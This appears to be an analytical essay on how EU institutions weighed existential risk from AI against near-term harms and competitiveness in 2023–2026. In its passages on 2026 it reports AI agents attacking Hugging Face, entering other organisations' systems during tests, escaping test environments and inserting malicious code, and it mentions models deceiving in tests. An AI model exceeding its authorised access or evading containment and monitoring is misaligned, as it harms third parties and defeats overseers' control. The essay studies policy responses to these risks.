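These experiments tested members of the public, students and AI experts, most of them in the United States and Britain. None tested EU officials or company executives. At most, therefore, the experiments show that scope neglect or availability could plausibly have led the Commission to give existential risk little attention, but they do not establish that either did.

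Officials may be less prone to some of these errors, because an impact assessment requires them to write down how many people a measure would affect, and specialists can correct a colleague who relies on one memorable case. But these procedures can worsen neglect if the form has no place for a danger that nobody can quantify. Executives may also ignore a risk they understand if others would bear most of the loss.

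Experience in office does not seem to make people less biased in general. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2018) tested serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel on decision tasks. The politicians were at least as prone as other citizens to several common errors, such as sticking with a failing policy because they had already invested in it. The tasks did not concern AI or extinction.

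A similar experiment could test the distraction claim on officials, whose decisions matter most. Researchers could brief half of a group on loss of control over AI, then ask everyone to divide a fixed budget between frontier-model safety, discrimination and unrelated problems such as road accidents. If the briefed officials gave more to safety and less to discrimination, the critics would have direct evidence for their claim. If the money came from road accidents instead, existential risk would be competing with problems outside AI. Varying the number of deaths in the briefing would also show whether officials neglect scope.

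## How EU leaders responded to the warnings of 2023 and the incidents of 2026

Two shocks offer a rough test of whether EU leaders were mainly waiting for evidence before acting. In 2023, hundreds of experts warned that AI could cause human extinction, though AI had done nothing comparable by then. In 2026, AI agents broke into computer systems. If they were mainly waiting for evidence, leaders should have responded more strongly to the incidents. Instead, the EU agreed on binding rules after the 2023 warnings, while the incidents have so far led mostly to speeches and requests for information.

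### Two different shocks

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute organised an open letter asking developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May researchers and the heads of several leading developers signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Both texts were about systems that did not yet exist, so officials who doubted the forecasts could not check them against past accidents.

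In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. These incidents are good evidence that agents can exceed their authorised limits when developers contain them badly. They are only indirect evidence about the risk of extinction, because nothing suggests that the developers permanently lost control.

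Europe had already had a different kind of shock that June, when President Trump ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its two most advanced models and the company switched them off for everyone. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports that European leaders then asked for access to the best American models at a G7 summit in France. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said it was in both sides' interest for Europeans to be able to use them safely.

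At the same summit she called for independent bodies to evaluate models before release, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ ζητά κοινή γραμμή με τις ΗΠΑ για τα προηγμένα AI μοντέλα* (2026). She compared this to aviation, where manufacturers test aircraft before they fly. Her interest in outside testing therefore predates the July attack.

### Three State of the Union speeches

Each September the Commission President sets out her plans to the European Parliament in the State of the Union speech. Von der Leyen gave the 2023, 2025 and 2026 speeches, so a change of leader can't explain the differences between them.

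Von der Leyen (2023), in *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, read out the whole statement on extinction. She told MEPs not to underestimate "the very real threats" and said that AI was moving faster than even its developers had expected. Her proposals were broader than the warning:

- For rules, she urged Parliament and the Council to finish the AI Act, which she called "pro-innovation".
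- She wanted a global panel of scientists, companies and independent experts to assess AI's risks and benefits, as an existing panel does for climate change.
- She asked companies to follow the Act's principles voluntarily before it came into force.
- She offered start-ups the use of Europe's supercomputers to train their models.

None of these proposals dealt specifically with extinction. In the same speech she announced that she had asked Mario Draghi for a report on competitiveness, in which he later criticised the Act's duties on the largest models.

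By 2025 the emphasis had moved to independence. *2025 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* (2025) begins with the words "Europe is in a fight". Science|Business' *Europe’s independence hinges on innovation, von der Leyen says* (2025) reports that she put competitiveness, research and innovation at the centre of the speech. According to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, she called European AI "crucial for our independence". Less than six weeks earlier, the systemic-risk duties in the AI Act, the EU's first law on extreme risks, had begun to apply. Judged by the speech alone, the EU would have seemed to be losing interest in those risks.

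In September 2026, von der Leyen again warned about the dangers of AI, Help Net Security reported in *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers*. She said new models would allow hacking on an unprecedented scale and would soon be in the hands of adversaries. She also warned about models that can help build more capable versions of themselves, and cited agents that had escaped their test environments or inserted malicious code. She said chief executives were telling the EU that it was time "to pace the frontier".

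Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026) describes this as support for a pause, but quotes her asking only for slower development. Neither Reuters nor Help Net Security quotes her mentioning extinction.

In her *State of the Union 2026 Address*, Von der Leyen (2026) still called reviving Europe's economy "our number one priority". Soares and Jahangir (2026) write in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means* that since 2025 she had come to think Europe could gain the most from AI without developing the frontier technology itself. That view makes a slowdown easier to support, because a region that expects to profit from using AI loses less when the leading American developers slow down.

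| | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and control | Quoted the warning of extinction | Not a main theme | Self-improving models and escaped agents |
| Competitiveness | Supercomputers for start-ups, Draghi's report | European AI as a condition of independence | Profit from using AI, whoever builds the leading models |
| Main promise on safety | Finish the AI Act | None prominent | Invite the leading developers, evaluate models with Canada and Britain |
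| What followed | Agreement on binding model duties within three months | Proposal to postpone high-risk duties | Industrial AI plan, but no public sign of the meeting by early December |

The other promises of 2023 had mixed results. Start-ups got access to supercomputers through centres the EU calls AI factories. The closest thing to the global panel is the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of Britain's 2023 summit rather than an EU initiative.

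### What the Commission did after the incidents

On 25 August, three weeks before the 2026 speech, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that the EU considers loss of control one of the most serious security risks (Cakirtekin, 2026). She would not say that she was afraid of it. She explained that the AI Act already requires providers to assess risks continuously and maintain safeguards.

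By 9 October she was stressing that Europe was well prepared. According to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026), she thought the Act was adequate to deal with rogue agents. Her two statements are compatible, since a law can be adequate for a serious risk. But hardly anyone could know yet whether the Act was adequate, because the Commission had been able to enforce the model duties for only two months.

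The News International also reports that in late August the Commission sent several AI companies further requests for information about how they reduce risks, how they comply with the rules and their intellectual property standards. These requests are the most concrete step the Commission took that summer, but they only make companies explain themselves and do not change how anyone builds or tests a model.

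The Commission might have sent the requests even without the July attack, because it gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. The questions about intellectual property, which have nothing to do with escaped agents, also suggest a more general check on compliance. A request for details of how developers isolate agents during tests, or an order to change those arrangements, would be better evidence that the Commission was reacting to the attack.

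### Parliament compares AI to nuclear weapons

In Parliament's debate of 22 October, several MEPs compared the risks of AI to those of nuclear weapons. Soares reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, called for a "strategic AI restraint treaty" modelled on arms control. Axel Voss, a German conservative, wanted international inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, with compulsory tests before AI systems reach the market. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who helped lead Parliament's work on the Omnibus, said the EU had to talk to China as well as the United States.

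MEPs from different parties therefore shared a concern about extreme risks, although they remained divided over regulation at home. Some also distrusted the source of the new alarm. Alexandra Geese, another German Green, said that technology "cannot be governed by a blog post". She meant the essay, echoed by von der Leyen, in which Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slower pace.

These MEPs compare AI to nuclear weapons, which shows how seriously they take it but gives little guidance on how a treaty would work. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium and count missiles, but a trained model is a file that someone can copy in hours. AI inspectors would probably have to monitor the chips and data centres used for training, and would have much more trouble finding copied models.

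On 12 November Parliament adopted a resolution by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. In it, MEPs called for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, covering technologies with global security and societal implications. But the resolution, as The Brussels Times describes it, is mainly about AI in elections, public administration and the EU's own institutions. MEPs also asked for new rights to protect people's identity and likeness, and for a parliamentary AI observatory that would need no extra money.

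About two-thirds of those who voted supported the resolution, but that figure doesn't measure support for a non-proliferation treaty, because an MEP who cared only about deepfakes in election campaigns had good reason to vote for the whole text. The resolution is also not binding.

### Advisers question whether existing safeguards are enough

On 16 November the Commission's scientific and ethics advisers published a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. It argues that traditional guard rails no longer suffice for AI, a less reassuring view than Virkkunen's a month earlier. Like Virkkunen, the advisers want the EU to enforce the AI Act, and they advise against weakening existing laws.

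The advisers would let lower-risk applications develop faster but require stronger testing, human oversight and effective safeguards for AI that is high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. For example, a town library could start using a book recommendation program tomorrow and switch it off next week if readers complain. An agent that manages a power grid would need much more testing first, particularly if the operator had dismissed the engineers who could run the grid without it.

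The advisers give weight to reversibility, which is closer to the concept of existential risk than most of what the leaders proposed and also covers gradual loss of control. They want Europe to be able to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it. Their statement is only advice, and the Commission is free to ignore it.

### The promised meeting with AI companies

Von der Leyen gave no date for her meeting with the leading AI developers. By early December, no news outlet seems to have reported that it had taken place or produced any result. The Commission may have held private talks, but these would hardly count as the public initiative she had announced.

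Competition law could be one obstacle, because Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between companies that limit technical development. A promise by rivals to slow down could break that rule unless it qualified for an exemption, so a meeting about "pacing the frontier" would need careful legal preparation. There is no public evidence that competition law caused the delay.

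National leaders heard from one AI company, Mistral, when they met in Dublin on 13 November. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* (2026) calls this their first in-depth discussion of AI. Mistral's speaker was Arthur Mensch, who has called warnings of extinction from AI science fiction. The leaders also heard from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research led to modern AI and one of the best-known scientists to give such warnings.

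Before the meeting, Irish Prime Minister Micheál Martin said the subjects would include regulation and innovation, technological sovereignty, and jobs and related risks, according to Yeni Şafak's *European leaders gather for informal meeting on AI, Ukraine*. Afterwards, The Brussels Times reports, von der Leyen talked about how many businesses use AI and about the €500 billion or more she thinks technological sovereignty needs. She also mentioned about €30 billion for seven "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*, describes the gigafactory plan as stalled. The leaders agreed to return to AI on 5 February 2027.

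The plans for industrial AI in the 2026 speech progressed faster. Von der Leyen had promised initiatives for November, and late that month her special envoy, Jim Snabe, delivered a blueprint. StartupCafe's *UE analizează simplificarea normelor AI* reports that it covers six sectors and proposes ten initiatives, including one to raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15 per cent. The blueprint includes simpler rules as one way to speed up progress. The Commission will review progress in March 2027.

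The blueprint is also only a set of recommendations, and writing recommendations is easier than getting rival American companies to agree. Even so, the work on industrial AI had a deadline and a person in charge, while the meeting on frontier risks apparently had neither.

### Fear of hacking is different from fear of extinction

Help Net Security notes that von der Leyen based her September argument on hacking. A criminal gang that uses AI to break into a hospital is misusing a model that does what the gang wants, so nobody has lost control of it. An attack on electricity or water supplies could be catastrophic, but threatening humanity's survival would take much more.

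The two dangers can also call for opposite policies. A hypothetical Finnish electricity company could use a model that is good at finding software flaws to repair its own systems before attackers find the flaws. If the company worries only about human hackers, it should get the model as soon as possible, but if it worries that the model might act on its own, it should keep the model away from the grid until someone has tested it thoroughly.

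European leaders mostly favoured early access in June. The National reports that they wanted the United States to treat Europe as a trusted partner, and that wider access would help G7 countries build cyber defences against rivals such as China. Von der Leyen returned to the subject in November, calling access to the most advanced models vital to Europe's prosperity and a question of geopolitical power, according to TRT Haber's *AB hızla sanayide yapay zekayı kullanmayı planlıyor*. She could consistently want developers to slow down and Europeans to have whatever they release, but she has put far more effort into access.

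Her remarks about self-improving models come closest to expressing concern for human survival, because self-improvement is one of the steps by which people could lose control of AI. Slowing such models down would address that danger directly, but it would also give defenders more time to fix software, so even someone who feared only hackers could support it.

Several critics thought von der Leyen relied too much on the industry. Soares and Jahangir quote Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute, who was unhappy that she had copied Anthropic's language "almost wholesale". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute welcomed von der Leyen's directness, but wanted red lines, independent evaluation of the most powerful systems and a plan for systems that nobody can show to be under human control. The plan is the most useful of these proposals, because existing law lets the Commission order a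 recall but von der Leyen has not said what would make her use that power.

Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory found it ironic that she praised guardrails while the Commission was loosening digital rules with the industry's help. This is a fair criticism of her record on near-term harms, but it applies less to loss of control because the Omnibus did not change the systemic-risk duties.

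### How the responses score

The table shows how each response rates on the four measures of priority. Only new steps related to loss of control or human survival count, so steps prompted only by fear of hacking get no credit.

| Response | Mention | Binding duties | Money and staff | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 speech and the AI Act deal | Strong | Strong | Some | None |
| 2025 speech | None | None | None | None |
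| Virkkunen's statements, 2026 | Strong | None | None | None |
| Information requests, 2026 | None | None | None | Some |
| 2026 speech | Strong | None | None | None |
| Parliament's debate and resolution, 2026 | Some | None | None | None |
| Advisers' statement, 2026 | Some | None | None | None |
| Dublin meeting, 2026 | Some | None | None | None |

Some of these scores are debatable. The 2023 deal gets "some" for money and staff because it led to the AI Office, but only part of that office works on safety. The 2026 speech could later gain a point there through joint evaluation with Canada and Britain, but reports of the speech mention no budget for that work. The information requests would score nothing if they turned out to be routine.

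The scores for 2026 also depend on what the EU had already done. It had already created duties on loss of control, so a lack of new duties shows less neglect in 2026 than it would have in 2023. Funding and enforcement are better tests of neglect, because the EU could have increased both much more.

### Which explanations fit

Under the evidence-standards theory, officials act only on documented harm, so they should have done little in 2023 and much more in 2026. Instead, they did more on binding duties in 2023 than in 2026. The theory fits their public statements better, since Virkkunen called loss of control one of the most serious security risks only weeks after AI agents had attacked a real company.

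The Council and Parliament's committees had already backed rules for general-purpose models before the statement on extinction appeared, so the warnings of 2023 only partly explain the AI Act. The warnings probably made it harder for France, Germany and Italy to remove those rules, and may have helped turn attention towards loss of control.

A better explanation is that negotiators in 2023 could add stricter rules to an unfinished bill. This fits the idea that a focusing event changes policy most when somebody already has a solution. In 2026 the EU had just finished amending the AI Act and had no similar bill in progress. Anyone who wanted new duties after the July attack would have had to reopen a law that businesses and governments had just stopped arguing about.

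The timing also suggests that officials were reassessing the risk before the attack. Von der Leyen asked for independent testing in June, when the hacking abilities of Anthropic's models were already causing concern. Attention rose sharply after July, as one would expect from a focusing event. Eunews' *AI and climate* (2026) quotes von der Leyen as saying "after the HuggingFace incident, developers are ringing the alarm".

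That attention may already be fading. In a video message of 3 December, reported in Calea Europeană's *Von der Leyen*, von der Leyen called for clear rules and human control but talked mostly about using AI in every region and sector. One message to a conference on adopting AI is weak evidence, but after 2023 extinction disappeared from her main themes within two years.

The Commission's limited powers over security explain less, because national leaders have those powers and did not discuss AI in depth until November 2026. Virkkunen's description of the risk in 2026 is also evidence against the theory that officials consider it small. She may still think the AI Act has already made it small enough, and the Commission has published no estimate that would settle the question.

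### Why two cases cannot settle the question

The kind of shock was only one of many differences between 2023 and 2026, any of which could have changed the response. By 2026, models had become far more capable, and the AI Act had gone from a draft to a law in force. In 2023 the American government persuaded seven companies to accept voluntary safety rules. In 2026 President Trump dismissed the alarm about safety, so von der Leyen risked a dispute with him by calling for a slowdown.

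The incidents also coincided with new warnings. Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace four days before von der Leyen's 2026 speech, and Jacob Coxon had just resigned from the company with a warning about extinction. Von der Leyen cited both the incidents and the chief executives. It is unclear from her speech whether either the attack on Hugging Face or the warnings alone would have been enough.

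The comparison is also uneven because officials have had three years to act on the warnings of 2023 and less than five months to act on the July attack. Comparing only the first three months after each speech is fairer and still shows a stronger response in 2023, but negotiators that year were finishing a bill that the Commission had proposed more than two years earlier.

Britain would make a useful third case, because it faced the same incidents without a law like the AI Act. If British ministers brought in binding rules on loss of control after July 2026, that would suggest the EU did little new mainly because it had already legislated. If they also responded with speeches and meetings, that explanation would be less convincing.

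## What a near-term focus costs and what it protects

The EU has binding duties on loss of control, but it plans to spend far more on adopting AI than on testing it, and the incidents of 2026 have so far changed little. Whether these priorities are a mistake depends mainly on how much the risk of extinction would fall with further precautions and what people would have to give up for them.

### Some precautions take years to build

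After a plane crash, investigators look for the cause and regulators change the rules, but nobody could do that after human extinction. Swoboda and colleagues argue that if superintelligent AI does threaten humanity's survival, people probably get only one chance to respond correctly.

In July 2026, a UN panel of 40 scientists and other experts warned that by the time there is enough evidence to understand advanced AI, it may be too late for effective safeguards, according to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*. The warning doesn't show that dangerous AI is close, but it is a reason to start early on precautions that take a long time to develop.

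Independent evaluation is one of these. The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* reports the panel's finding that existing safety tools often depend on limited test data that companies choose to disclose. To check those data, a public body would need specialists, secure computers and legal access to the models. Even a panel that only reviews evidence takes time to set up. In *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres credits an earlier advisory body with recommending the UN panel. The panel first met in March 2026, and its first full assessment is due in 2027.

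International verification could take much longer. Stix and Maas (2021) recall in *Bridging the Gap* that the first attempt to put nuclear weapons under global control, the Baruch Plan of 1946, failed. In the 1950s and 1960s, a group of technical and social scientists agreed on the narrower goal of limiting missile defences and cultivated contacts among American officials and Soviet scientists. The resulting treaty came in 1972, 26 years after the Baruch Plan.

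Emergency powers are quicker to create, but they work best if legislators write them before a crisis. A law could state who may halt a training run, on what evidence, for how long, and how the company can appeal. Without such a law, a government facing an escaped AI system would have to improvise, and it would be less likely to respect rights or to succeed. The Commission can already order a recall, but a recall does little about copies on other people's servers.

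### The expected-value argument

The expected number of deaths from a disaster is its probability multiplied by the number of people it would kill. If AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction, the expected number of deaths among the EU's 450 million residents is 4.5 million, almost as many as die there of all causes in a normal year. This figure excludes everyone outside the EU and everyone not yet born.

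No policy would remove the whole risk, so the figure that matters is the change a policy makes:

expected deaths prevented = chance of extinction × share of that chance the policy removes × population

The table applies this formula to a hypothetical safety programme that costs €1 billion.

| Chance of extinction | Share removed | Expected deaths prevented in the EU | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
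| 10% | 10% | 4.5 million | About €220 |
| 1% | 1% | 45,000 | About €22,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 45 | About €22 million |

European transport planners assume that preventing one death is worth roughly €3 million. At that value, the programme is a bargain in the first two rows and a waste of money in the third. The reduction in the chance of extinction needed to break even is less than one ten-thousandth of a percentage point.

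Even someone who cares only about EU residents alive today, and who applies an ordinary discount rate, could conclude that Europe spends too little on preventing extinction. The argument therefore doesn't depend on counting trillions of future people.

### Where the calculation becomes unreliable

The least supported number in the formula is the share of the risk that a policy removes. Researchers have surveys on the chance of extinction, with widely varying answers, but nobody has ever observed a policy preventing extinction. The share could even be negative. For example, a European ban on training large models might move the work to a country with weaker oversight. Spending more on the ban would then increase expected deaths, and the formula would not show this.

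Counting future generations makes the problem worse. If we use Bostrom's figure of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, the programme in the third row saves a billion lives in expectation instead of 45. Almost any policy then looks worthwhile, no matter how improbable the danger or how weak the remedy. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed stranger asks for a man's wallet and promises him a huge reward tomorrow. However little the man believes the promise, the stranger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look rational.

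The same arithmetic can also be used to argue for faster AI development, by pairing a tiny probability with a vivid enough story about another threat. CEPS points out that AI could help with other threats to survival, such as pandemics and climate change. If delaying AI lowered the risk of extinction from AI by 0.1 percentage points but raised the risk from engineered pandemics by 0.2, the delay would do more harm than good.

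Ignoring probabilities below some threshold would avoid this, but the threshold would be arbitrary, and people could split a large risk into many small ones that fall below it. Counting only people alive today is simpler. It leaves out something most people value, but it allows a proposal to fail, as in the third row.

Some critics would discard probabilities of existential risk from AI altogether. The title of a 2024 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, listed in their guide *At a glance*, calls them "too unreliable to inform policy". In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they explain the difficulty by comparing an asteroid with nuclear war. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. It was either on course or not, and further measurements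 settled the question. A 10 per cent chance of nuclear war mostly reflects events that have not happened yet, so more observation would do little to settle it.

*AI as Normal Technology* calls a risk "speculative" if research might show that it is zero. It includes catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system acts against people's intentions with disastrous results. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to creating such a category and then giving it low priority. The response to an asteroid with a 2 per cent chance of impact supports this objection, because the sensible course was to take more measurements quickly. The risk from AI is harder to measure than an asteroid's path because some models already behave deceptively in tests.

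### The case for putting present harms first

People already harmed by AI can say what happened to them and who was responsible. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*, the UN panel linked chatbots that reinforce users' beliefs, whether true or false, to severe mental-health incidents, including documented deaths. A bereaved family still has a claim to an investigation and compensation, even if a larger disaster is possible.

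The strength of an approach based on rights is that it recognizes wrongs to individuals. If a tax authority's software wrongly accuses a mother of fraud, the state has wronged her, and it can't make amends by slightly lowering everyone's risk of extinction. Rights also give some support to precautions against extinction, since people alive today have a right not to be killed by a reckless company.

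Loi, Müller and Spielkamp argue in their position paper for AlgorithmWatch that extreme scenarios are convenient for AI companies. A ban on emotionally manipulative chatbots would reduce a company's profits this year. The possibility of superintelligence doesn't reduce them, because either AI stays under control and the profits continue, or everyone dies and profits no longer matter. A company can therefore fund research on extinction and look responsible without addressing the problems that are more expensive for it to fix.

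That is a plausible account of what companies like to talk about, but it fits EU law less well. The systemic-risk duties cost developers money now, and failing a test can delay a release. Swoboda and colleagues add that frightening politicians is a risky strategy for a company that wants less regulation. In 2023 the AI ethicist Joanna Bryson suggested that the statement on extinction was really about slowing or misdirecting the AI Act (Sætra and Danaher, 2023, *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*). If that was the aim, it failed, because the Act ended up with stricter duties for the companies whose leaders had signed the statement.

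Loi, Müller and Spielkamp also object that talk of superintelligence treats the technology as inevitable. They argue that this shifts the debate to how to align it with human values, when citizens should first decide what kinds of AI they want and who may build them. This is a good criticism of companies that describe superintelligence as their destiny, but it doesn't apply to people who want a pause, since they assume societies can choose not to build a technology.

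Their most important point is that today's decisions should leave behind parliaments, regulators and courts that can deal with whatever problems arise. Any response to loss of control over AI would need the same institutions, so weakening them to save money would be a mistake even for someone who cared only about preventing extinction.

CEPS objects more broadly that survival is only one of the things people want from the future. It cites governments that have committed to preserving four kinds of "capital": financial and physical, human, social and natural. Extinction would destroy all four, so governments still have reason to prevent it. But a government that put every available euro into preventing extinction would neglect schools and rivers for very small reductions in risk.

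### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will change the world as much as electricity did, and about as gradually. Companies have to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators before a new ability has much effect. In Persuasion's July 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan called existential threats a valid worry and said he was glad people were researching them. But he expected AI's largest effects, good and bad, to take decades.

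On this view, gradual adoption also filters out dangerous systems. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ran red lights or stole the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and think AI can help detect it. They think discrimination, inequality and the concentration of power are far more important than misalignment if AI is a normal technology.

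They also doubt that anyone can usefully prepare for superintelligence yet. Jotwell quotes their comparison with the first Industrial Revolution, when it would have made sense to plan for an industrial world but not to try to predict computers. They expect people to be better able to prepare if superintelligence comes closer.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a problem for the filter argument, because OpenAI's agents were still being tested and nobody had yet trusted them with consequential work. A filter at the point of adoption cannot stop an accident during testing. The advice to prepare later also depends on there being enough warning, which the UN panel doubts.

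*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI comparable to earlier technologies. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, adds that AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records take superintelligence seriously. He also distinguishes the direction of AI progress from its speed and scale. An official could therefore accept that AI will increasingly help to build better AI and still doubt that this will lead to superintelligence within a few years.

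In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through AI that improves itself. In a September 2026 note, he argued that people can stay in control if they stay involved at enough points in the development process. He thought this control could fail if AI systems ran the whole cycle of building their successors, and that this closed loop was a better target for regulation than thresholds on computing power.

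EU law uses a computing threshold to decide which models face the strictest duties, and mentions models that train other models only in a recital. A duty to notify the AI Office before letting AI systems develop their successors without people would address the main fear of those who expect superintelligence soon. If Narayanan is right that people will remain the bottleneck, few developers would ever have to give this notice, so the duty would add little burden.

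### What slower deployment would cost

No reliable estimate exists of what Europe would lose by deploying AI more slowly, but a rough calculation shows how the loss depends on the size of the eventual gain and the length of the delay. Suppose AI eventually raises the EU's annual output of about €18 trillion by 2 per cent, or €360 billion. If adoption runs a year late throughout, the total loss is about €360 billion, spread over the years adoption takes.

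Health benefits would also come later. The UN panel's examples include earlier detection of breast cancer and faster vaccine development. Nearly 5 million people die in the EU each year, so if AI eventually prevented one in a hundred of those deaths, a year's delay would mean almost 50,000 more deaths.

At €3 million per death prevented, both losses together would be worth accepting if the delay lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.04 percentage points. Most delays in Europe would lower it by less than that. If a hospital in Lisbon waits a year before using software to read scans, its patients miss out on a year of the software's benefits and get almost no protection against loss of control, because frontier development elsewhere continues as before.

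Slowing frontier development would cost less and reduce the risk more, because companies could keep using existing models. If only a tenth of the benefits depend on models that don't exist yet, the break-even point falls to about 0.004 percentage points. Mint's November 2026 opinion column *Data-centre slowdown* supports the idea that existing models can provide most of the benefits. It argues that mainstream businesses adopt AI slowly and that only a few can fully use the newest abilities. But Europe cannot slow the frontier alone, since the leading developers are American and Chinese.

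The assumed 2 per cent gain could be far too high or too low. The UN panel found it unclear whether productivity gains will lead to broader economic growth. On the other hand, a pause in frontier development would forgo much larger benefits if it delayed a model that could greatly accelerate medical research.

### How far the two aims overlap

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) call the division between near-term and long-term camps a mistake. They argue that people who worry about the distant future should care about today's policies and collaborations, because these affect what is possible later, and that people who work on present harms can benefit from the other camp's forecasting and contingency planning.

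The terms "near-term" and "long-term" cause some of the confusion. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Prunkl and Whittlestone show that researchers use "long-term" both for advanced abilities and for distant effects. Face recognition already exists, but a government that used it to suppress all opposition could change a country for generations. People tend to neglect problems like this when they split the debate into only two camps.

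Stix and Maas suggest that the camps cooperate without settling their differences. Stix, who also worked as a coordinator of the Commission's expert group on AI, and Maas borrow a term from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", for cases in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights came about in this way. They propose four areas for such agreements:

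- norms for publishing AI research that others could misuse
- limits on military AI
- protection of public debate from disinformation
- protection of people's autonomy from surveillance and hidden influence.

The last of these would help both someone worried about intrusive advertising today and someone who fears a future regime could use AI to make its values permanent.

Stix and Maas warn that divided experts lose influence because politicians start to treat them as competing interest groups. They also see dangers in hasty agreement, which can collapse when circumstances change, cut short a discussion that would have produced a better policy, or be too vague to commit anyone to anything. The statement by the Commission's advisers runs some risk of being this vague. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) lists four broad recommendations, such as keeping the rules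 strong and building independent capacity to evaluate models. Both camps could accept these and still disagree about which tests to pay for.

Sætra and Danaher would approach such disagreements with ordinary risk management. They imagine a chemicals company in which one executive worries about spills and another about the long-term survival of the business. A competent board would deal with both, in proportion to each risk. It can tolerate a risk, treat it, transfer it to somebody else or stop the activity that causes it. A regulator who decided to tolerate the risk of extinction for now would at least have to say so and give reasons.

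Their chart of likelihood against impact is less helpful for extinction, which they tentatively place at low likelihood and very high impact. "Low" could mean 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent, and whether a programme is worth its cost depends on which. They also acknowledge that some critics regard calculating such risks as political in itself.

### Incident reports, liability, audits and staff

The advisers want reporting to cover near misses as well as actual harm. Reports of near-term harms reveal patterns that a single victim cannot see, such as a credit program that keeps rejecting people from one district. Reports of loss of control help people learn before a disaster, because an agent that escapes its test environment without doing damage may expose the same weakness as one that causes harm. The two aims compete for analysts' time. An office that received 10,000 complaints about wrong decisions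 and ten reports of escaped agents would need separate teams, or the ten reports could go unread.

Liability mostly helps with near-term harms, though it could also discourage smaller accidents with AI agents. Claimants and courts handle most of the enforcement, so it takes little from a regulator's budget. Withdrawing the AI Liability Directive therefore freed hardly any resources for work on extreme risks.

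Audits are among the few measures that people with very different views of AI support. Sætra and Danaher mention them as possible common ground. Narayanan and Kapoor say in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, that both camps accept auditing, transparency requirements and "safe harbors", which legally protect outsiders who do safety research. The same right of access lets one auditor check for discrimination and another for dangerous abilities. But comparing a model's answers about men and women doesn't show whether it would evade monitoring, so someone still has to decide how much time each test gets.

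Work on near-term and existential risks competes most directly for evaluation staff, though sharing helps here too. Suppose a test laboratory costs €10 million a year, with €6 million going to computers, security and lawyers that any kind of test would need, and €4 million to specialists. Separate laboratories for discrimination and loss of control would cost €20 million, while a joint one with both teams of specialists would cost €14 million.

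| Measure | Near-term harms it reduces | Extreme risks it reduces | What the aims compete for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Repeated errors in hiring, credit and benefits | Repeated failures to contain agents | Analysts' time |
| Liability | Harms with identifiable victims | Smaller accidents that could precede larger ones | Mainly parliamentary time |
| Audits | Discrimination and privacy loss | Dangerous abilities and poor containment | Auditors' time |
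| Evaluation staff | Harms common to many products built on one model | Loss of control, weapons and cyberattacks | Salaries and computing |

These sums are small compared with EU spending on AI. Moving 1 per cent of the €1 billion Apply AI Strategy to safety evaluation would more than double the AI Office's €9 million tender. The EU could pay for many more tests of both kinds without choosing between them, if it could find qualified people to do them.

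Some critics argue that ordinary precautions make separate work on extinction unnecessary. They say AI becomes dangerous only through human recklessness, malice or bad judgement, so reducing those faults would deal with existential risk as well. Swoboda and colleagues, who call this the argument from human frailty, reply that regulators would still have to study the extreme scenarios to know which faults matter most. A company could have excellent rules against biased data and still fail to isolate a model that is good at hacking.

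### Where Europe would still have to choose

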